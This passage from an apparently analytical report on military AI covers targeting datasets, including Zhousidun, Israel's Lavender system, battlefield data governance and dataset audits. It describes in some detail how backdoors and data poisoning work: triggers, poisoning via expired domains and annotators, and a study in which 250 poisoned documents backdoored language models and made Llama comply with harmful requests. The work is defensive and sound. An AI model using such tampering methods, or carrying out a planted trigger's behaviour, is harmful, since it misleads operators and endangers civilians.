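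The researchers trained YOLOv8, a widely used detection model, on Zhousidun and tested it on the dataset's own test images. They then built a synthetic scene of one destroyer in moderate seas and tested the model on views from all around the ship. The main score was mean average precision, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. A detection counted as correct only if the predicted box overlapped the true one enough.

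| Test images | Mean average precision | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhousidun's own test set | 0.926 | not given | not given |
| Synthetic scene, all angles | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic scene, slanted views | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Synthetic scene, near-overhead views | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

The model missed about three quarters of the radars and launchers in the synthetic scene. The difference between real and computer-made pictures may explain some of the drop. The scene had no other ships that the model could mistake for a destroyer, so the high precision is less reassuring than it looks. Gupta and colleagues doubt that any military would field this model, but they think a small number of real drone images could make it powerful.

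### Labelling people

Every Zhousidun label refers to something visible, but no image shows that a person belongs to an armed group. An analyst has to infer membership from evidence such as phone contacts, payments and informants' reports. The analyst first has to decide what counts as membership, such as whether it includes a police officer on the group's payroll or someone who left two years ago. A model trained on the resulting labels reflects that decision, usually without any record of how easily it could have gone the other way.

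In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the Israeli military (IDF, 2024) says its procedures allow analysts to designate people as targets if they are members of an organised armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", or take a direct part in hostilities. Hamas has also run Gaza's government, so the everyday phrase "works for Hamas" covers many people outside this legal definition.

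According to Truthout's *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*, leaked documents show that the Israeli military uploaded these photographs to Amazon's cloud to use the company's facial recognition. A face match can in principle be checked against other records of who someone is, but even a correct match does not show whether that person is a fighter.

### Lavender

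The best-known example of a system that labels people is Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The main source is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, based on testimony from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

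Engineers reportedly gave Lavender information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, which describes such a system without naming Lavender, gives examples of characteristics that could raise a person's score: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or often changing address. These characteristics could also be common among civilians in a war.

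Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who wrote a 2026 paper on Lavender with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. The training data contain some confirmed militants, and everyone else is unlabelled, whether militant or civilian. The model can therefore learn directly only how likely someone with a given profile is to be on the list of known militants. Turning that into the probability of being a militant takes an assumption:

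P(on the list | profile) = c × P(militant | profile)

Here c is the share of all militants who are on the list. If Israel had listed one militant in five, c would be 0.2, and a profile with a 10% chance of being on the list would have a 50% chance of belonging to a militant. This works only if everyone on the list is a militant and militants of every kind are equally likely to be on it.

Lavender's training data may have been unrepresentative and partly mislabelled. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The known operatives available as training examples would therefore have been mainly more important members, while the system's main purpose was to find junior ones. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender also said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers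 in the training data. If so, the model would have given higher scores to other people whose communications resembled a civil defence worker's. The claim about civil defence workers is the most important one about Lavender's training data, but it comes from one anonymous source.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred randomly chosen targets by hand and found Lavender 90% accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the sample contained 300 people and was representative, the true error rate was probably about 7% to 13%. On a list of 37,000, roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people would be wrongly marked.

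Uncertainty about what counted as a correct identification weakens the 90% figure more than sampling error does. +972 Magazine describes the check in one place as measuring affiliation with Hamas and in another as measuring membership of its military wing. If, hypothetically, 1,000 marked people included 700 fighters, 200 police or civil defence workers and 100 people with no connection to Hamas, checkers who accepted any affiliation would report 90% accuracy, while those who accepted only fighters would report 70%. A check that uses the labellers' own definition therefore cannot reveal an error in that definition.

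The figure also applies only to the score threshold at which the staff took the sample. The senior officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", which would normally reduce precision. He said the army also sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system then flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

But he attributed most of Lavender's mistakes to suspected militants giving their phones to a son, a brother or a stranger. These are errors in the intelligence records, not in the training data. Other Israeli tools also depend on phones. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes reports of a system that tracked more than a million phones to estimate how fully residents had evacuated each of 620 areas of Gaza.

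Review was reportedly too brief to catch either kind of error. The senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. That check would not catch a civilian man marked by mistake. Witnesses disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it happened only in the first week or two of the war, which would mean it ended at about the time the army approved Lavender's lists. Another said that, a few weeks later, everyone Lavender marked went into the system for tracking targets to their homes.

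### The Israeli reply and later evidence

The Israeli military rejects this account. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being listed in it cannot by itself make someone a target. According to the military, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The military updated the page containing this description in October 2026 and still calls the claim that AI selected targets autonomously completely false. In its response to the Guardian, it also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

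That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, he described a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also insisted people made the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that Israel had such a tool by 2021, but it does not show how officers used Lavender two years later.

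Both accounts of human review could be partly true. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures are thought to have differed between sectors and commanders. There could have been a rule requiring independent examination that some officers ignored, or that their superiors told them to ignore. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post report, adds that senior Israeli officers disagreed about the quality of intelligence from AI and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny. This supports the general concern but not the specific figures.

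The documentary *NAZA*, which premiered in Venice in September 2026, features 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff. UA.News' *NAZA Premieres in Venice Featuring Testimony From Israeli Military Personnel* reports that one participant says Lavender flagged up to 70,000 phone numbers and made mistakes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier figure of 37,000 people, since the new figure counts phone numbers.

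The film adds less independent evidence than one might expect from 24 witnesses. Its co-director, Yuval Abraham, also reported the 2024 investigation, and KNBA's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) notes that much of the material had already been published. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the witnesses discuss different subjects, that the film does not show independent verification, and that the makers gave the military no chance to reply. In The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), Abraham answers that the team verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they described, and that Guardian editors had access to the raw material.

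Woodcock and Rehak do not settle the matter either, since they rely on the same press investigations and on whether the described system is technically plausible, which it is. The training list, the definition its labellers used and the results of the sample check would resolve most of the open questions, but the military's account includes none of them.

Records made after a strike could hide the error rate further. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını*, an openly partisan Turkish summary of a later +972 investigation, says that when someone who had been flagged was killed, the army recorded that person as a terrorist. If that is true and engineers later trained a model on those records, the training data would include past mistakes labelled as confirmed examples.

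### Who controls battlefield data

An army can correct labels only if it has access to them. Kot and colleagues explain that under US law, the government generally gets unlimited rights to a product's technical data only if public money alone paid for its development. A contractor that invested its own money can withhold much more. In 2024 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US Defense Department, found that the department often could not get data from systems it subscribed to or had helped to build. A government in that position may own a recognition model but be unable to find out how its training data were labelled.

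The same problem could occur in Ukraine, where many private technology companies have arrived since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Their drones and software routinely record the war. Kot and colleagues warn that without common standards and a government claim to the data, each company will build up a separate store that Ukraine's armed forces cannot use. They do not measure how much data Ukraine has already lost this way.

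The paper proposes that defence ministries manage battlefield data as a club good, an economics term for something that many people can use without using it up, but from which others can be excluded, such as a members' library. Battlefield data do not run out when someone copies them, and in principle anyone present can record them. States have a security reason to restrict access, which makes the data an "artificial club good". The paper argues that defence ministries should be in charge because public money pays for the operations that produce the data and because governments have committed themselves to reliable military AI.

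A ministry would decide which agencies, allies and vetted contractors could join. It would set common formats and quality standards, monitor access, punish misuse and arbitrate disputes over intellectual property. A separate body would check that collection respected human rights. Each service would maintain its own data and make them available to the others in a compatible form, so there would be no single archive. Contractors would have to test their products on the shared data before the military adopted them.

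None of the governments reviewed has gone this far. Of eight countries and NATO, only Germany, Britain and the United States had published policies for controlling battlefield data, and only the American policies were designed to use those data for developing AI. Companies may resist giving up data they regard as their own. Kot and colleagues reply that firms would gain access to everyone else's data. That would help a start-up more than a large company that already has plenty.

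A shared pool could also spread mistakes. If several contractors train on the same mislabelled trucks, their models will tend to make the same errors, and comparing the models will not reveal them. Mandatory testing on data that developers have already seen would repeat the problem of the overused test set. A ministry would need to keep some data secret for testing and tell every user when it corrected a label.

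Civilians who appear in the footage would not belong to the club. Privacy International's *On the Applicable Legal Frameworks and Regulatory Gaps* objects that people's data are already used to help build military tools without their knowledge or consent. Military data can also be reused outside the military. Pangeanic's *Battlefield Data for AI*, a blog post by a company in the data business, argues that a wartime emergency does not justify later using the data in delivery drones or police robots.

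Afina and Grand-Clément look to civilian rules for possible safeguards. CIGI notes that the UN's main initiatives on data governance do not focus on military AI. European data protection law allows exceptions for defence, but each must be necessary and proportionate, so a government cannot give everything military a blanket exemption. If that test were applied to a targeting dataset, officials would have to justify collecting a civilian's phone records before an engineer could use them as a training example.

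## How training data can be tampered with

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change how a model behaves, whereas the labelling mistakes described so far are accidental. Poisoning also differs from camouflage, which deceives a finished model without changing it, and from planting a false entry in a target database, which can mislead staff even if every model they use works properly.

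### Lower accuracy or a hidden backdoor

An attacker may want to make the model worse overall. If enough launchers in the training data are labelled "truck", the model will miss launchers everywhere. Engineers would see recall fall on a correctly labelled test set. They might blame careless annotators, but they would know that the model was poor.

A backdoor is much harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in the image. The model then gives the answer the attacker wants. The trigger can be a physical object. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists T-shirts, stickers and exercise balls among the objects researchers have used.

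Suppose a backdoor makes the launcher model from the earlier example miss any launcher with a certain marking. The model still finds 90 of the 100 launchers in the test set, because none of them has the marking. Testing it on another 10,000 ordinary images would not reveal the backdoor, because an accuracy test measures performance only on the kinds of image it contains, and the testers do not know which marking to include.

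Backdoors can create false targets as well as hide real ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes four effects a trigger can have on an object detector: it can delete the box around an object, add a box where there is nothing, move a box or change its class. In one of the report's pictures, the model finds every zebra except the one with a small patch. In a military system, a deleted box could hide a launcher, and a changed class could cause the system to identify a bus as a launcher.

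Tampering can also go unnoticed when the test images come from the same altered collection as the training images. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) shows this with eight vehicle classes from MSTAR, the public radar dataset. The researchers made two altered versions in which the background revealed the vehicle's class, in one case through a single pixel. Models trained on these versions scored 99.3% and 99.86% on test images with the same alterations, but only 92.68% and 82.18% on the original images. Engineers who had randomly split either altered collection into training and test images would have seen only the higher score. A clean test set from another source exposes this kind of tampering, but it would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger it did not contain.

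These planted clues work the same way as the accidental shortcuts that models learn from snow or sand, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". An enemy who discovers one can exploit it without having touched the training data. A strange trigger in a model is therefore not in itself evidence of sabotage.

### Ways into a military supply chain

Public images are the source most exposed to tampering, since anyone can publish a dataset like Zhousidun. The images in a large dataset may also be spread over many websites, some of which later close. According to a 2023 talk recounted by Reese and colleagues, someone could buy an expired web address and replace the images stored there. The dataset could then change after one team has checked it and before another downloads it.

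Outside annotators have permission to change labels, so they can tamper with the training data without breaking into a system. Checking their labels helps but does not catch everything. Researchers have poisoned image datasets without any single example looking suspicious, so a reviewer who checks images one at a time may find nothing wrong.

Developers often start from a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large dataset, and adapt it with their own images. Early experiments on image classifiers showed that a backdoor can survive this further training. An attacker with access to the model can also insert a backdoor by changing the model's internal numbers directly, without altering the data. In either case, even a complete check of a ministry's own dataset would not reveal the backdoor.

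Federated learning would let allies train a model together while keeping their images secret, but it would also prevent them from checking each other's labels. Each participant trains on its own images and sends only the resulting changes to the model. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) simulates federated learning on radar images of vehicles and ships, with some participants poisoning their own share either once or in every round. Captured data are worse in one respect, because the army that seizes a hard drive cannot trust anyone who could explain where its contents came from.

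Tampering may be hardest to prevent when a model is retrained on battlefield footage, because the enemy controls what the cameras see. *The Battle with Data* (Whitty, 2022), an article by a Marine Corps officer, suggests that consistent camouflage could make a weapon look different in the training data than it does in operations. Unusual ways of using weapons could have a similar effect. The footage would be authentic and the labels correct, so a search for altered files would find nothing. Whitty recommends comparing a retrained model's results with its earlier ones, since a decline may reveal compromised data, but this works only if the test includes vehicles as they look now.

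If a language model looks up documents, attackers can manipulate it without tampering with its training. Reese and colleagues describe experiments in which attackers inserted malicious records into the document store a model consults. In a targeting system, the equivalent would be a corrupted intelligence record, which retraining the model would not fix.

### How much altered data it takes

Attackers do not need to control much of a dataset. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), an early paper, reported that a small number of altered training images made a recognition model give the attacker's chosen answer for more than 90% of images containing a trigger pattern, also chosen by the attacker. None of the defences tested was effective.

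The most extensive evidence on how much training data an attacker must alter concerns language models, not image recognisers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports work by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 altered documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

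The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's normal training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training text. At the smallest model's percentage, poisoning the largest would have taken about 5,400 documents.

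The number of altered examples also mattered most when the researchers gave existing models further training. They planted a backdoor that made Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well the backdoor worked. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The figure of 250 may not apply directly to targeting. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. An attacker might instead want a model to omit one kind of evidence from its summaries, which could take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that developers normally add. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The study also does not show that image recognisers need a similar number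 of examples, or that the number they need stays constant as datasets grow.

If the number of altered examples matters more than their share of the data, any rule that limits untrusted data to a small percentage protects large collections far less than small ones. A 1% limit would allow 10,000 unvetted images in a collection of a million, but only six in a collection the size of Zhousidun, which has 608 images.

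How much training data an attacker must alter also depends on the method. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) simulated an attack on software that classifies radio signals, which is a different task from recognising vehicles in radar images. With 5% of the training data altered, the trigger worked about 95% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary signals held up. Two other published attacks had to alter 12% and 15% of the data to achieve the same success rate.

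### From edited images to real vehicles

Most of these experiments add the trigger to a computer file. An enemy hiding a real launcher would have to put the trigger on the launcher, and the trigger would have to work at the distances and angles from which a drone might film it. *BadDet+* (2026), a paper on object detectors, cites earlier evidence that triggers drawn by computer transfer poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs. Training with pictures of real triggers reduced this problem, so poor transfer makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

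A physical trigger is harder to use against radar, because it has to change the echo and not just the vehicle's appearance. *SAIPAS* (2025) reports that attacks on radar target recognition had been demonstrated only in simulation. The paper concerns deceiving finished models, but a radar backdoor with a physical trigger would face much the same problem. An enemy who stages battlefield footage avoids it, since the sensor records real vehicles from the start.

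### What TrojAI found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began the TrojAI programme in 2020. It addressed a common problem in procurement, where an agency has to decide whether to trust a supplier's finished model without being able to see the training data. The programme's testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models' tasks included classifying images, detecting objects and analysing text, but not radar recognition. Research teams submitted software to detect backdoors, which the testers ran on models the teams had never seen.

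Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is fast, but it worked less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would cause the suspicious behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably the more successful of the two.

The testers scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. In the two rounds on object detection, the task closest to finding vehicles in drone video, the best reported trigger-inversion results were 0.96 and 0.93.

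Those are good scores, but the conditions were favourable. For the first of these rounds, the teams could develop their software on 144 models built in the same way as the hidden ones. A ministry buying a single model would probably have no comparable set. Backdoors were also far more common than they are likely to be in practice, and rarity lowers precision here as it does with launchers. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, and a detector caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 10% of clean models, only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

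False alarms were a persistent problem in the programme, because a badly trained model can make the same errors as a sabotaged one. Backdoors that work only some of the time were usually about as easy to detect as reliable ones in models that answer questions about a text. But in a small test on large language models, four detectors that had been perfect on reliable backdoors did worse on less reliable ones to varying degrees, and at least one did little better than guessing. An attacker whose vehicles pass many cameras might accept a trigger that often fails.

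Engineers who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The available methods can weaken a backdoor, but they usually make the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and nobody can be certain that the model is clean afterwards. An army that found a backdoor in its only launcher model would have to choose between using a repaired model it could not fully trust and doing without one until it had trained a replacement.

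### What SABER set out to test

TrojAI examined models on their own, whereas an enemy would face a whole system with several sensors, data links and operators. DARPA set up the Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme to study attacks under those conditions. It aims to build an exemplary "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. SABER covers several kinds of attack, including poisoning.

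According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the plan covered about two years of work. After four months of preparation, the red team would spend nine months attacking unmanned ground vehicles in four exercises, then repeat the process with drones. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) refers to a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team would have to consider effects on several sensors. It would also receive different amounts of information about the systems, which would help show how much an attacker needs to know.

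No SABER results appear to be public, so the programme so far shows that attacks are a concern, but not how well they work. Future results may be less relevant to a platform such as Maven than to vehicles that navigate by themselves.

### Laboratory results and field cases

DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) notes that most demonstrations of these attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. In describing the need for *SABER*, the agency adds that nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown".

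There appears to be no publicly documented case of a poisoned military targeting model. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers had run TrojAI's detectors on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

In civilian life, attackers have uploaded models containing malicious code to a public collection, and an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. Neither case is known to have involved a hidden trigger. The closest civilian parallel to staged battlefield footage is probably spammers' effort to shift what Gmail's filter treats as spam by gradually changing what they send.

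The lack of a publicly known military case of tampering is only weak evidence that none has occurred. An army that found a backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret, and one that relied on accuracy tests might never find it. But the known errors can be explained without sabotage. A change of viewing angle is enough to explain the Air Force program's failure, and the Minab strike involved an outdated record.

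## How a targeting dataset can be audited

In a dataset audit, someone able to report failure checks where the dataset came from, whether it is complete, whether its labels are correct and whether it has been tampered with. The audit has to look for both careless mistakes and sabotage, and a method that finds one may be nearly useless for finding the other. It covers only training data, so it would not catch an outdated intelligence record like the one for the school in Minab.

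A ministry that holds a million labelled images may want to know whether it can safely train a recognition model on them. The steps below examine the files first, then the labels and finally the model.

### Listing the data and their origins

The auditor first needs a complete list of the records. Each entry should give the image's source, sensor, place and date, who labelled it and under which instructions, and every later change. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) also recommends keeping the sensor's calibration details and the scripts used to clean the data. Without those scripts, nobody can tell which images a cleaning program removed.

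The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones without detection. An engineer who permanently crops or flips an image would store the result as a new entry and describe the change.

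An auditor can use a list of each image's source and labeller to find, for example, that 40,000 images have no known source or that one contractor labelled every launcher. The list does not prove that its entries are true, because a contractor could write "drone footage, March" beside images downloaded from a public website and the entry would look complete.

Deleted images are difficult to audit because no one can relabel them, though the ledger can record who deleted them and why. CIGI notes that privacy law sometimes requires deletion, and according to the NSA guidance, users may need to remove old material.

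### Hashes, hash trees and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces 64 characters, whether the file is one photograph or a year of video. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. An auditor who has the old hash can therefore tell whether a file has changed without keeping a copy of the original.

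A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, combines the hashes of many records into one. With eight records it works like this:

1. A program hashes each record, including its label and origin as well as the image. This gives eight hashes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It pairs those four to get two, then pairs the two to get a single hash, called the root.
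4. The owner of the dataset publishes the root or gives it to the auditor.

If anyone changes one label, the hash of that record changes, and so does every hash above it in the tree, including the root. To find the changed record, the auditor compares the old and new trees from the top and follows the branch where the hashes differ.

The tree also lets the owner prove that one record belongs to the dataset without showing the others. For record 3, the owner reveals the record, the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with the original. In a dataset of a million records, the proof needs only 20 hashes. The owner must hand over the root before the auditor chooses which records to inspect, or the owner could correct those records first.

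A digital signature links the root to a named signer. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The NSA guidance recommends that the original data carry a signature and that whoever makes a later revision sign that revision. If the dataset fails this check before a training run, engineers should stop the run and audit the whole database.

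A valid digital signature shows that a file has not changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the label is correct. If an annotator mistakes a bus for a launcher and signs the record, the signature will still be valid. The same is true of authentic footage of vehicles that an enemy staged for the camera, and of anything signed with a stolen key.

Hashes work best for detecting changes made as a dataset passes from one organisation to another, such as when someone buys an expired web address and replaces the images it hosted. According to the NSA guidance, buying enough addresses to poison a dataset would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one collection. If the dataset's makers publish a hash for each image, anyone who downloads the dataset can identify and discard the replacements. Hashes are less useful for images gathered directly from the web,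 because there is no trusted original to compare them with.

Identical images also have identical hashes, so a program can quickly find exact copies. It has to hash each image without its label, which also exposes copies that annotators labelled differently. Near-copies, such as successive video frames, have unrelated hashes, but a program can find them by shrinking and blurring each image and comparing the results. The auditor should search especially for matches between the training and test sets.

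A test set may not be independent of the training data even if a search for duplicate images finds no matches. Two flights over the same depot a week apart may produce images that no program would detect as copies, even though they show the same six parked trucks. The auditor can only rule this out by checking the list of places and dates.

### Relabelling a random sample

None of these checks shows whether the labels are right. To test that, the auditor has experienced analysts relabel a random sample of records without seeing the original labels. Where possible, the analysts should use better evidence than the first annotators had.

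Suppose they relabel 3,000 of the million images and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that a sample of n records contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect result, known as the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 records, the bound is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. This is a very good result, but the full dataset could still contain 1,000 wrong labels. If annotators had mislabeled 1% of the images, the sample would have contained about 30 errors.

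Now suppose a saboteur altered 250 of the million records, the number of poisoned documents that was enough to plant a backdoor in the language models that Souly and colleagues tested. Each altered record has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all of them is:

(1 − 3,000 ÷ 1,000,000)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.47

The auditors would miss the sabotage about 47% of the time, and they would still correctly report an error rate below 0.1%. Random sampling therefore measures carelessness better than it finds sabotage. Larger samples help, but they take time:

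| Records relabelled | Upper bound if no errors appear | Chance of missing all 250 altered records | Work at one minute per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 47% | 50 hours |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 5% | 200 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 500 hours |

Two hundred hours is not much work for a ministry. Recognising altered records is harder, and the figures in the table hold only if analysts can do it on sight. If no single image looks wrong, relabelling all one million would not reveal the alterations.

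The list of origins can make sampling much more effective. Suppose the auditors have reason to suspect one annotator, who labelled 10,000 images, including all 250 altered ones. A random sample of 300 of that annotator's images would miss every altered image only about once in 2,000 audits.

Rare classes need their own samples. If 1% of the images show launchers, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 30. Even if an auditor finds no errors in those 30, the error rate for launchers could still be nearly 10%, which would be far too high for the class that matters most. The auditor can avoid this by drawing, say, 3,000 images labelled "launcher" and another 3,000 of the vehicles most easily confused with launchers.

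Analysts who relabel a dataset using the original instructions cannot detect a bad definition in those instructions. The reported check on Lavender had this weakness. The audit report should therefore print the definition next to the error rate.

### Searching for wrong labels with a model

A model can help people find the labels most likely to be wrong. One common method, confident learning, looks for images whose labels disagree with a model's confident predictions:

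1. Engineers divide the data into, say, five parts. They train a model on four parts, have it classify the fifth, and repeat this until every image has a prediction from a model that did not learn from it.
2. For each class, they calculate the model's average confidence in that class over all the images with that label. This average becomes the threshold for the class.
3. They flag an image if the model's confidence in some other class is above that class's threshold.
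4. People examine the flagged images and correct the labels that are wrong.

If a model's average confidence in "launcher" is 70% for images labelled "launcher", the method flags an image labelled "truck" that scores 85% for "launcher", because the score is above that average. Separate thresholds for each class are useful because a model's confidence may be lower for launchers in general than for trucks. Counting the flags by class also gives an estimate of how often annotators labelled launchers as trucks, or the reverse.

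This method finds scattered mistakes far more efficiently than random sampling, but it works badly when the mistakes follow a pattern. If annotators labelled every long bus in one region as a launcher, all five models would learn to do the same, so their predictions would match the wrong labels. Backdoors can go undetected for the same reason. If 250 altered images are spread over the five parts, each model trains on about 200 of them and may well learn that the trigger means "truck". It would then agree with the false labels on the other 50.

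The method also flags correct labels on unusual images. The NSA guidance recommends using anomaly detection to remove suspicious data before training. In a targeting dataset, people should check the flagged images before removing any, because an unusual image may be the only example of a launcher in heavy rain.

### Gaps in coverage

Even if every label is right, the dataset may lack whole kinds of scene. An auditor can check this by counting examples for each combination of region, season and sensor, and by counting civilian look-alikes separately from targets. The counts should be of distinct sites or flights, not of frames. An invented extract might look like this:

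| | Desert | Towns, dry season | Towns, rainy season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with launchers | 60 | 25 | 0 |
| Sites with buses, fuel tankers or cranes | 4 | 30 | 0 |

The desert column is more dangerous than the empty column because its gap is harder to see. The dataset appears to have plenty of desert images, but they cover 60 launcher sites and only four sites with similar civilian vehicles, so a model could learn that any long vehicle on sand is a launcher. The ministry could fix this quite cheaply by filming more desert bus routes.

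Five regions, four seasons and three sensors already make a grid of 60 combinations, before the auditor separates them by class or viewing angle. The NSA guidance calls for representative data but does not say how many examples are enough. A full grid confirms that the examples exist, but the auditor has to test the model to find out how well it recognises them. The grid also omits any condition its designers did not think of, a weakness that *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* finds in military test scenarios too.

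### Looking for backdoors

The detectors research teams built for TrojAI examine a finished model without its training data. An auditor who has the data can also train comparison models on the same images, some with known backdoors and some without, and use these models to calibrate the detectors.

The auditor can also look at how a model represents the images within each class. If 250 images labeled "truck" form a tight group far from the other truck images, analysts should find out what they have in common. The auditor can then train separate models on data from different contractors and compare their outputs, since a backdoor planted by one contractor would affect only the model trained on that contractor's data, unless the contractors shared the poisoned images.

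None of these tests can prove that a dataset is clean, because each works only if the trigger leaves a trace it can detect. Some of the official advice is also weaker against backdoors than against other tampering. The NSA guidance suggests adding clean data until the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data made little difference. The guidance also says that an abrupt change in a model's performance is more likely to mean an attack and a gradual one to mean changing conditions, but a backdoor may not change ordinary performance at all.

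A ministry can measure how well its auditors find errors by planting some. Suppose an independent team secretly swaps 100 labels and adds a small mark to 100 other images to imitate a hidden trigger. If the auditors find 95 of the swapped labels but only 10 of the marked images, then their finding no other problems is good evidence that the labels are correct but poor evidence that the dataset is free of triggers. The team must keep a list of what it planted so that engineers can remove all of it before training.

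### Proving which data a model learned from

An audit of a targeting dataset is of little use if the contractor trained the model on different images, so the auditor also needs evidence that the model was trained on that dataset. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define a "proof of training data" as a procedure by which a developer convinces an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular model.

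The auditor could repeat the whole training run and compare the results. This would cost as much as the original, and small variations in the hardware mean that even two honest runs do not produce exactly the same model. In the procedure the paper proposes, the developer instead hands over the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints. The auditor then checks them in several ways:

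- The developer must derive the model's starting numbers and the order of the training examples from a hash of the dataset. Changing one example changes the whole order, so it is very hard to invent a second dataset that would have led to the same model.
- A model does unusually well on examples it has just learned from, and the effect then fades. The auditor tests the checkpoints on a small sample of examples to see whether this happens where the declared order predicts.
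- The auditor retrains the model over any suspicious stretch and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

With a 1% sample of the data, the first two checks add only about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, and retraining adds more. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, the checks detected runs spliced together, invented checkpoints and claims to have used data that the model was not trained on.

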